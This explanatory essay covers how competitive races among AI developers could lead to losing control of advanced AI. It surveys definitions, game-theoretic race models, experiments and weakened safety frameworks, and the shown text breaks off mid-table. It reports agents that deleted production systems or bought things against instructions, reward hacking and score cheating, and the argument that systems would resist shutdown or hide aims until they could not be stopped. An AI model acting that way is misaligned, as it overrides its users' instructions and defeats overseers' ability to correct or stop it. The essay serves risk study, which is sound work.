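# How developers in a race could lose control of an advanced AI system

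## What losing control means and how the scenario runs

In AI safety, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, note that California's Senate Bill 53 lists loss of control among the critical safety incidents that AI developers should identify and report, and that the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act treats it as a systemic risk.

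Competition is one route to that state. Several companies, or the countries behind them, each want to be first to build a very powerful system, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses the danger of losing control alongside two that arms races have always carried: falling behind a rival and setting off a war. The paper is about the United States and China, but the mechanism applies equally to two companies in the same city.

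The scenario is a chain of five links, and each link raises a question of its own.

1. Two or more developers become rivals for a prize that they believe will go to whoever finishes first. What does that belief do to the care each of them takes, and can the rivals themselves call the race off?
2. To save time, they take fewer precautions. Which ones do they drop, and what would those precautions have caught?
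3. One of them builds a very capable system without having verified what it will pursue. Does it help, at that point, that the developer meant well?
4. Containment fails: the system gets past the limits on what it can reach and affect. Why should limits that hold for ordinary software not hold here?
5. Recovery fails too. People notice, try to correct the system or shut it down, and cannot. Is that plausible, or does somebody always find the plug?

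Every step in this chain has to happen for the disaster to occur. Multiplying the steps' probabilities as if they were independent underestimates the risk, because a race makes several of them more likely at once. A developer in a hurry tests less, builds weaker barriers and has nobody free to plan for an emergency shutdown. Even without a race, a lone developer could make all the same mistakes out of carelessness. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists accidents inside organisations as a separate category from the AI race.

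### Degrees of loss

Official definitions differ on how severe a failure must be to count as loss of control. The EU code defines the risk as one of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, written by a large panel of experts, reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". An agent that ignores an instruction and then stops when its user closes the window meets a literal reading of the EU definition but falls far short of the report's.

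Stix and colleagues tried to define loss of control by looking at what people describe when they write about it. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios, and kept the 12 specific enough for them to estimate the cost of the damage. They used that cost as a proxy for both severity, meaning how many people an event harms and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. From this they derived three degrees of loss of control.

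The mildest kind of loss of control is deviation, a lapse that does limited harm and that people can easily stop. They give two real examples. A coding agent wiped a production database after its user had told it to change nothing, and OpenAI's Operator agent bought a product when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest one. They cap deviation at about $1.4 billion in damage, a threshold for national-scale events taken from a US government assessment and adjusted for inflation.

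Bounded loss of control lies above that line. The damage is great, and recovery is slow and expensive but possible. In one published scenario, CyberChain Reaction, an AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow almost to a halt. People eventually take the systems offline despite the AI system's resistance. Eight of the 12 priced scenarios fall in this middle band. The other four end in human extinction, the standard case of strict loss of control, in which the harm is total and irreversible.

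Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control, though they allow that some deviations may be early warnings. Excluding it seems right, because a term that covers every shopping agent that disobeys an instruction is too broad to describe what people fear. The boundaries between their categories are less trustworthy than the categories themselves, because the sample is only twelve imagined scenarios and the same damage estimate supplies both severity and persistence. The chart's two axes therefore show the same information, and the method can't distinguish an event that is terrible but brief from one that is fairly mild but impossible to undo.

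There may also be no visible moment when developers lose control. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect loss of control, describes two forms it could take. In one, an agent escapes the environment where it started and gathers resources for itself, which requires abilities that the study judged no system had fully demonstrated by June 2026. In the other, an institution legitimately deploys an agent, which then optimises past the bounds its operators had in mind. The study gives a small example from December 2025, when a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was given a routine bug to fix, deleted the production environment in order to rebuild it, and caused a 13-hour outage. Bollinger and colleagues worry more about the slower version, in which the agent doesn't need to outwit anyone. As agents prove useful, operators read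 their output less critically, lose track of what the agents have already done, and hand over decisions they never meant to give away.

### Alignment, containment and misuse

Alignment and containment are two different safeguards that could prevent all this. Alignment means that an AI system pursues what its developers, or people at large, want it to pursue. Containment limits what the system can reach and affect, whatever it pursues. Developers who have only one of these safeguards ought to know which one it is.

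Containment has become a practical matter because so many AI systems now work as agents. An agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools and computers that let it change things. It opens files, runs programs, searches the web, reads the results and decides what to do next. Stix and colleagues distinguish a system's affordances, which are the resources and opportunities its surroundings offer, from its permissions, which are what its operators have authorised it to do with them. The agent that wiped the database could do so because its access allowed deletion. If it had only had permission to read, the same misjudgement would not have deleted anything.

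Developers therefore run agents in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where an agent can write files, break things and start again without affecting any real system. This protection lasts only as long as the isolation does, and the isolation failed in several incidents in 2026.

Misuse is a separate problem, in which people do harm with an AI system that obeys them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a case from 2022 in which researchers took a system for designing harmless medicines and changed its scoring so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. The system did exactly what its users had set it to do, and making it more obedient would only have made it a more effective weapon. Misuse can also lead to loss of control, since a malicious person might deliberately release an agent that nobody can then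 recall. But the two problems need different remedies, because keeping a powerful system away from malicious people does not help well-intentioned people control it.

### Aims that nobody chose

Developers of modern AI train a system rather than writing its aims as lines of code, so it could pursue something they did not intend. During training, the system tries things, a scoring process rewards some results and not others, and an automatic procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers to make whatever scored well more likely next time. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the British statistician I. J. Good expected that training a machine would resemble training a baby, by demonstration and by positive and negative reinforcement. He added in a note that reinforcement was liable to produce decisions whose logic the designers did not fully understand.

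A system's "aim" means the outcome its behaviour tends to bring about in different circumstances. Training shapes that tendency only through the score, and this can go wrong in at least two ways.

In reward hacking, the system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, gives the example of a chess-playing robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its designers define success as making that count as large as possible, the robot can increase the number without playing chess. Hendrycks and colleagues call the general pattern proxy gaming, the pursuit of a flawed objective to an extreme degree. Stix and colleagues point to real AI systems that cheat to get artificially high scores on tests. Omohundro proposed defining success by what one wants to happen in the world. That is sound advice,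 but a training process needs a quantity that a computer can calculate millions of times, and "what we actually want" can't be calculated that way.

Goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns an aim that matches the intended one only in training, can occur even when the score is flawless. Suppose developers train a system on a video game and reward it for reaching a coin, which is at the far right of every training level. "Reach the coin" and "run to the right" earn identical rewards, so training does not favour either aim. If somebody then moves the coin, the system may run straight past it, still jumping and dodging skilfully. More testing on the original levels would not have revealed the fault. Developers have to work out which new conditions would expose it and then test under them, which is slow work that a hurried developer has reason to skip.

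### From wrong aims to danger

A system that runs past a coin is faulty but harmless. A wrong aim becomes dangerous only if a further condition holds, and the argument for that condition is much older than the technology.

The usual starting point for the scenario is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good was optimistic about this, and he opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the novelist and mathematician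 Vernor Vinge complained that Good had left out the disturbing part, which is that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

Good later came to share the worry. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, reprints his 1970 reply to people who proposed simply switching the power off. He answered that the machine could recommend who its operators should be and that they be paid well, and later replace them with robots. The same timeline cites an author named Cade, who argued in 1966 that rivalry would lead some nation to hand its decisions to a machine. A nation that restricted what its machine could know would get little use out of it, while a nation that did not would in effect surrender its decisions to it. Because a nation that surrendered its decisions would dominate the others, at least one would do so. Good had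 pictured the same rivalry more cheerfully in 1962, writing that if the first two machines arose in America and Russia, they would presumably meet at a summit conference and decide to merge.

None of this explained why a machine would resist its makers. Omohundro gave a reason in a lecture (2007) and in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper published the following year. He describes "drives" as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and his lecture illustrates them with a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. The robot can't win games while switched off, so by its own measure any action that leads to being switched off is bad. It would win more games with more computing power, so it has reason to acquire some. It would win fewer games if an engineer changed its goal, so it has reason to prevent that too. All three tendencies follow from the goal of winning at chess,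 without a designer building them in.

Omohundro held that this applies to almost any sufficiently powerful system, however its designers build it. His claim depends heavily on a further argument about self-improvement. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel and ending up no better off by its own standards. A system able to inspect and improve itself would have reason to remove such faults, and as it did so it would behave more and more like the consistent maximiser of economic theory. A system that cannot rewrite itself, or whose tendencies remain inconsistent, may fit that description only loosely.

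The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the argument into its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defends two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant system could care only about the number of paperclips in the universe. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate goals are useful for nearly all final ones, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Two examples are staying in existence and keeping one's present goals unchanged. The case for self-preservation assumes a goal that extends some way into the future, and Bostrom lists situations in which an agent would have reason to change its own goals, for instance to make a promise that others can believe.

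Critics have challenged both orthogonality and instrumental convergence. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examines objections from four directions. One is moral realism: if there are moral facts, perhaps a mind intelligent enough to see them would act on them. Bostrom replies that by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and that a system could have all of this while lacking whatever faculty makes moral facts compelling. The reply works, but it makes orthogonality a claim about what is possible, not about what current training methods will tend to produce. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests instrumental convergence using decision theory, with desires picked at random, and asks whether it supports Bostrom's further conclusion that catastrophe is the default outcome. That step deserves scrutiny,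 because even if many goals give some reason to gather resources, that reason may not outweigh everything else in a particular system.

The argument doesn't require the system to be malicious or conscious. The chess robot has no grudge against its engineers, but they are an obstacle to its playing more chess. Good answered the objection about consciousness in 1962 by pointing out that homing missiles behave as if they had motives, whether or not they feel anything. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge like those people feel. He observed that hardly anyone has a drive to fill in a tax return, yet people with very different goals all do it, because trouble with the tax office would interfere with any of those goals.

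Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) considers a system that has found a way to fulfil its goal that its sponsor would hate, but is still too weak to resist correction. It may best serve its goal by hiding the idea until nobody can stop it. Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for the change in behaviour that follows. If such systems are possible, good behaviour under test is weak evidence of good aims, because a safe system and one waiting to act would give the same answers. Bostrom divides the remedies into capability control (containment) and motivation selection (alignment). According to a summary of his argument at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), one or the other must be in place before a system becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Afterwards it may be impossible to impose any limit. The Oxford Martin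 School's description of the book compares humanity's position then with that of gorillas now, whose fate depends more on people than on gorillas. It adds that people have the advantage of making the first move. Developers in a race have less time to prepare that move.

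## How competition lowers each developer's precautions

Precautions take time, and a slow developer can lose a race. Researchers use game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to work out how many precautions a sensible developer would give up, and whether it would give up more or fewer if it knew how its rivals were doing. Much of the later literature builds on a short model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an eight-page technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016.

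### The 2013 model

There are n teams, each trying to build the first powerful AI system. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams never finish their systems, so their precautions make no difference.

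Suppose one team has capability 1.5 and chooses s = 0.9, while its rival has capability 1.2 and chooses s = 0.5. Their scores are 0.6 and 0.7, so the weaker team wins and the chance of disaster is 50%. It would have been 10% if the stronger team had won.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

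The maximum ability, μ, determines how much ability matters compared with haste. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, that rarely makes up for being less able. If μ is close to 0, the teams are nearly equal in ability and haste decides the race, so in equilibrium they take almost no precautions.

The equilibrium here is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reach it gradually, with one team reducing its precautions a little, the others reducing theirs in response, and so on until no team gains by reducing them further.

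### What a team gains by cutting a corner

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε.

The cut changes the winner only if the team would otherwise have finished second, less than ε behind the leader. The probability of finishing second is 1/n, and the probability that the gap is less than ε in that case is about nε/μ. Their product is ε/μ, so the number of teams cancels out. When the cut changes the winner, the team replaces a rival's attempt, worth (1 − e)s to it, with its own, worth s. It gains es from this, so its expected gain from the cut is εes/μ.

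The cost arises in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Those have probability 1/n, and in each of them the chance of disaster goes up by ε, so the expected cost is ε/n. The team goes on cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the cost:

es/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, the teams take every precaution and there is no risk. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

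Extra rivals weaken precautions further because they make each team less likely to win, and so less likely to have to live with the results of its own haste. They don't make any particular cut in precautions more likely to win the race.

### Why knowing more usually raises the risk

With private information, each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals'. The same balancing of gain against cost gives

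s(x) = x/K, where K = e(n − 1) + 1, up to a maximum of 1

Weaker teams take fewer precautions. A weak team rarely wins, so cutting precautions rarely harms it, while even a small cut raises its slim chance of winning by a large proportion. Averaged over the winner's possible capabilities, the probability of disaster is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)K) when μ is below K, and Kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) when μ is K or more.

With public information, every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader's safety level depends on the gap Δ between the top two teams. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up would have to lower its own to just under s − Δ to overtake, so winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader chooses that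 safety level, again up to a maximum of 1. Averaged over all possible gaps, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is below e. When μ is e or more, (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) is added to that probability.

With μ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
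| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

These figures are useful for comparing scenarios, not for forecasting, because nobody has measured μ or e for AI development. Halving the enmity between two teams nearly halves the risk. Going from two teams to five raises the risk more than any change in what the teams know.

Information about where teams stand in the race raises the risk because it lets a team cut corners when doing so would help it win. A team without this information has to choose one level of precaution for every situation it might be in, and it has a reason to be careful because haste would gain it nothing in many of them. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, no longer has that reason.

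Public information is usually worse than private information because it produces dangerous races more often. With private information, a race is dangerous when the winner is weak, which can happen only if all the other teams are weak too. The probability of that falls in proportion to 1/μⁿ as μ grows. With public information, a race is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close, and the probability of that falls only in proportion to 1/μ.

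Private information can be more dangerous than public information when both enmity and μ are low. With private information, a team takes full precautions only if its capability reaches K, which is at least 1 however friendly the teams are. With public information, the leading team takes full precautions if its lead is at least e, which can be small. For two teams with e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 56% with private information and 42% with public information. At this level of enmity, the two risks are equal when μ = 5/3. At full enmity, private information is never the more dangerous of the two. Even when it is, the teams would be safest with no information about any team's capability, including their own.

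Extra teams can also lower the risk instead of raising it, but only with private information. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because a weak team seldom wins in a larger field.

Armstrong and colleagues were cautious about recommending secrecy on the basis of these results, because secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Trust lowers enmity, which reduces the risk in every version of the model. They also defended the no-information case as fairly realistic for its time, since organisations knew their own resources but had no idea how hard AI would be to build. That defence is weaker now, because developers know a good deal about what works and can test each other's released systems.

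### What the model leaves out

The teams all choose once, at the same time. A real developer makes thousands of such choices over several years. It may become more careful if it comes to believe its own system is dangerous, or less careful as it nears the end of the race. It can also learn by waiting. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the chance that a system is safe rises towards certainty the longer its developer studies it before deployment, so the developer must choose when to stop studying and deploy.

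In the model, every team also has the same enmity towards every other, though Armstrong and colleagues mention that one could vary this. For two teams with public information, their reasoning implies that the e in the leader's limit of Δ/e is the runner-up's enmity, because the limit comes from the runner-up's temptation to overtake. A leader with no enmity towards its rival would therefore still have to reduce its precautions if the rival's enmity were high enough.

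The model assumes that safety always slows a team down, and that each additional unit of safety does so by the same amount. This overstates how much some precautions slow a team. A test that finds a fault early can save months of rework, and customers prefer a system that does what they ask. A developer would take those precautions with or without a race. The assumption better fits precautions that benefit the developer little, such as holding back a finished system for another three months of testing.

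The model's most doubtful assumption seems to be that each team knows exactly how much risk it is running. Rendall and colleagues point out that even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe, and that the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone. A team running a 40% risk has knowingly accepted it in the model, but a real team might sincerely believe the same risk is 2%. Lowering enmity between teams would not correct that kind of error.

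It can be hard to know how dangerous a new technology is, even with a theory for calculating the risk. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes how the physicist Edward Teller feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and urged the US government to delay so that physicists could do more calculations. The calculations showed that this was improbable, but Teller and some colleagues kept worrying until after the test. AI developers have no theory comparable to the one those physicists used that would let them work out what a trained system will pursue.

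### Luck and the number of rivals

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose players are states, add luck. If the two scores are k₁ and k₂, the first player wins with probability

exp(mk₁)/(exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

The number m is the race's decisiveness. With m = 1, a score advantage of 0.1 raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 52%. The same advantage raises the chance to 65% with m = 6 and to more than 99% with m = 50. The 2013 model is the special case in which m grows without limit.

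Luck makes the players more careful, because giving up safety only slightly improves their chance of winning. It also changes the result about information, because players who know they are closely matched have much less reason to cut corners when the smallest advantage doesn't decide the race. In the main worked example, with enmity at 0.9, public information is riskier than private information when m is above about 6 and safer when m is below that. Having no information is still at least as safe as having private information.

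Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the harm that secrecy can do with the missile race of the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959. The United States hurried to catch up. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The example illustrates well what happens when a developer wrongly believes that it is behind. It is weak evidence for the model, though, because the paper offers only one case for each combination of information and gap, and nobody can measure m for a race in progress.

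A small advantage matters a great deal if the first developer to finish can stay ahead permanently, as it might if its AI systems do the research for their successors, but it matters less if rivals can copy an advance within a few months. The 2013 result about public and private information depends on which of these is true.

Newer work still suggests that adding rivals is dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, they shift resources towards speed. Above a critical number, they keep racing even though they expect the technology's arrival to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so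 it may as well stay in and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources can make the outcome safer only when the number of firms is below the critical number, because they then spend some of the extra resources on safety.

### Races with many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race as a series of rounds. In each round a player develops either safely, at a cost, or unsafely, which is free and v times as fast. Players earn some income for finishing each round and a large prize for finishing the last. A player who was always unsafe loses everything with probability p, and one who was unsafe half the time runs half that risk. Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 players who tend to adopt the strategy of whoever is earning more. Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and the rest start safe and then repeat their rival's last move.

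In a short race the prize matters far more than the income, and two thresholds follow.

- If everyone is unsafe, everyone finishes v times as fast but keeps the winnings only with probability 1 − p. The players as a group do better by being safe if v(1 − p) is less than 1, which means that p is above 1 − 1/v.
- A safe player gets half the prize against another safe player and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe player gets the whole prize against a safe player and half against another unsafe one, which is three times as much in total before allowing for speed and setbacks. Safe play therefore spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3v).

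If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, all the teams would be better off developing safely, but they develop unsafely anyway. Having more than two teams widens this range, because a larger group is more likely to include one that ignores safety and wins.

In a long race, the income from each round outweighs the distant prize, and safe strategies usually take over. A belief that the finish is near may therefore do harm by leading developers to skip precautions, even if the belief is false. The result below 33%, where unsafe development is better for the group, needs more caution. Welfare in this model means the players' average earnings, and in the main version only the developer that has a setback bears the loss, so the model has little bearing on disasters that harm people outside the race.

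*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment rather than in rounds. Each firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink as its rival's grows. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' full speed, and disaster can strike only while the more capable firm is ahead of that research. The outcome depends on the rate of disaster during that time. In one numerical setting, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace if this rate is below 0.5 per unit of time, and racing forever is not an equilibrium if it is above 1. Between those values, both outcomes are possible, and a firm that slows down alone does slightly worse than one that keeps racing (0.3396 against 0.3448, as multiples of its initial profit rate).

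A moderate danger can be worse than a severe one, because it isn't frightening enough to change anyone's behaviour. Developers may not know the risk, which makes this worse, since firms that underestimate the danger will behave as if the risk were low.

Fudenberg and Koh also reach the opposite conclusion about information from the 2013 model. In their model, firms can hide their internal systems until release. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before its rival notices, so at intermediate levels of risk, firms can sustain a safe pace only if the delay is short enough. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of information. In the 2013 model, teams learn each other's abilities before anyone moves and can't respond to each other's actions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn about each other's conduct in time to react.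 Only this second kind of openness gives a firm a reason to hold back, because its rival can see whether it has sped up and respond.

### People playing the race for money

These results all concern imaginary players, but Han later helped test a version of the repeated race on real people. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards.

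The researchers paired the participants and told them each represented a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit. If both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

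Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

The researchers calculated that two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 68 units each before accounting for the risk of a setback. That risk reduced the expected payoff to about 61 units in the version with a 10% maximum risk, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. In the two riskier versions, both players could therefore expect far less from always choosing Unsafe than from always choosing Safe. Players still chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both, compared with 64% in the 10% version.

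Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference. A player's appetite for risk, which they measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how often that player chose Unsafe. They added the 10% version after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. The findings that gave the paper its title come from exploratory analyses, which deserve less confidence than a successful prediction registered in advance.

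The clearest of these findings, though tentative, is that players who had just chosen Safe were more likely to switch to Unsafe if their rival had just chosen Unsafe. Their odds of switching were about 1.8 times as high as when the rival had chosen Safe. In the analysis that the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless overall than others, the estimated effect is less than half as large and narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may reflect differences in recklessness between pairs that were there from the start.

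The effect of being behind is weaker still. In the study's regression, when both players had just chosen Safe, each step of advantage lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. A player who would choose Unsafe half the time when level would therefore choose it 57% of the time when one step behind and 43% when one step ahead. The estimate is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out what the player did in the first round.

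After a player's own Unsafe choice, the pattern reverses, and players who were further ahead were somewhat *more* likely to choose Unsafe again. Averaged over all histories, being behind had no clear effect. The data therefore support a weaker claim than the title makes. Falling behind seems to tempt people who have so far been careful, but it does not explain most of the unsafe choices in the experiment.

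Choosing Unsafe puts players ahead, so the effect of a player's position is hard to separate from the effect of its past choices. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Humans Are More Diverse*, a study in which language models played versions of the same race. In the human data, winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. Separating the two effects would take an experiment that put players ahead or behind at random.

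### The strategies behind the choices

To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han fitted a simulation with four strategies. One always plays Safe and another always plays Unsafe. The other two copy the rival's last move, one after opening with Safe and the other after opening with Unsafe. When simulated players reliably adopt whichever strategy earns most, always playing Unsafe dominates at the 10% maximum, opening with Unsafe and then copying the rival dominates at 60%, and opening with Safe and then copying the rival dominates at 90%.

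That simulation predicts the participants' choices poorly. Pham and colleagues report that it predicted Unsafe choices 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three levels of risk, while participants actually chose Unsafe 64%, 56% and 56% of the time. In the version that fits best, players respond only weakly to earnings. When one strategy earns 50 units more than another, players copy it 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With that much noise, the simulation can reproduce the averages but no longer explains much about why participants chose as they did.

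Pham and colleagues also sorted the human players into types by their sequences of moves. About 39% were cautious starters, and 50% were aggressive starters who tended to match their opponents' moves. Only 6% were what the study calls catch-up players. The groups overlap considerably, so the exact shares mean little, but they too suggest that the fear of falling behind drove only a minority of players.

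Each language model behaved fairly consistently across runs, but the models differed widely from one another. Over the first five rounds, one small OpenAI model chose Unsafe 17% of the time and one of Google's chose it 83% of the time, under the same rules and payoffs. People chose it 56% of the time on average, but individuals, unlike runs of any one model, were spread across nearly the whole range. Some of the variation between models may be due to confusion. A small open model that Pham and colleagues tested separately could recite the rules almost perfectly but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The incentives in a race do not determine how a particular player behaves, which is a problem for game-theoretic models that only find the equilibrium.

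### From players to companies

The experiment shows that ordinary people will take large risks to beat a stranger to a £2 prize, and that making the risk larger doesn't reliably stop them. The participants had no investors to satisfy or ideology to defend. It would be surprising if companies with far more at stake were immune to the same pressure.

But the experiment can't show that competition caused the risk-taking, because Fernández Domingos and Han varied only the risk, and every participant had a rival. Some of the Unsafe choices may have come from the higher pay in each round, which players would have wanted even without a rival. Comparing these players with people who developed the same technology alone, for the same payoffs, would have tested the central claim of the race literature directly.

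The setback also struck only the winner, so players could avoid it by losing. At the 90% maximum, the best strategy in the simulation is to stay half a step behind a reckless rival and let the rival take the risk. A developer whose rival builds a dangerous AI system first has no such protection. This could make companies more careful than the players, since they would suffer from a rival's disaster as well as their own. It could also make them less careful, for the reason Dziuda gives.

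Companies differ from the players in other ways that the game could not include. They have boards, regulators, insurers and a reputation to lose, and their staff can object or leave. They can talk to each other, which the players could not, and they have to guess at risks that the players saw on screen after every round. Evidence of how real developers trade speed against safety has to come from what they have cut when they were in a hurry.

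## What hurried developers give up in testing, monitoring and time

In 2025 and 2026, while competing hard with one another, the leading AI companies shortened some of their tests, loosened many of their written safety commitments and rearranged several safety teams. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, cautions against assuming that competition caused all such changes. Reliable systems also have commercial benefits, and liability can make haste expensive, so anyone who blames competition for a weaker precaution has to show that it had that effect in that case. A fair test is whether the developer would probably have done the same thing without a close rival.

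Experts tend to expect harm from competition. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 of them anonymously in three rounds in late 2025. The panel rated competitive dynamics the most severe of 24 risks, tied with dangerous capabilities. It gave competition a 16.6% chance of leading to catastrophe within five years if nobody adds precautions specific to AI, and 10% or less if companies and governments take pragmatic ones. Catastrophe here includes financial losses of more than $100 billion, so these aren't estimates of losing control. They are also expert opinion, which can't replace evidence of what developers did.

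### Less time for testing

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers for safety evaluations from several months to a few days. Testers of GPT-4, which came out in 2023, had six months. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

Both explanations could be right. A computer can run thousands of standard tests overnight, and a developer would want that efficiency with or without a rival. But an automated test checks for faults somebody has already thought of. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into the work. Goal misgeneralisation is easy to miss in the same way. Automation explains why OpenAI could run the old tests faster, but competition is the more natural explanation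 for why it used the time saved to release sooner instead of looking for new problems.

### Loosened commitments

Most large developers publish a safety framework, in which they list the capabilities they consider dangerous, describe how they will test for them and commit to a response if a model has one. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy.

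The second version of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to check first that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Anthropic went further in early 2026. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that version 3 of Anthropic's policy removed the promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic would now delay a model only if it held a significant lead.

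Competition is fairly clearly the cause here, because both companies' conditions refer to their rivals. Anthropic's new position is close to the leader's strategy in the public-information version of the 2013 race model, where the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows.

The argument for such clauses holds for misuse but not for loss of control. If a rival has already released a system that helps people build weapons, withholding a similar one protects hardly anybody. But a second system whose aims nobody has verified adds a second chance of disaster, whatever happens with the first. And if every developer adopts a clause like OpenAI's, one careless company can lower the standard for all of them.

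Other changes are harder to notice. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of safety frameworks, commitment by commitment, for the seven developers that had published more than one labelled version. Across 12 revisions, Zhu found 306 significant changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them (75%), the developer weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The table covers six of the revisions.

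| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
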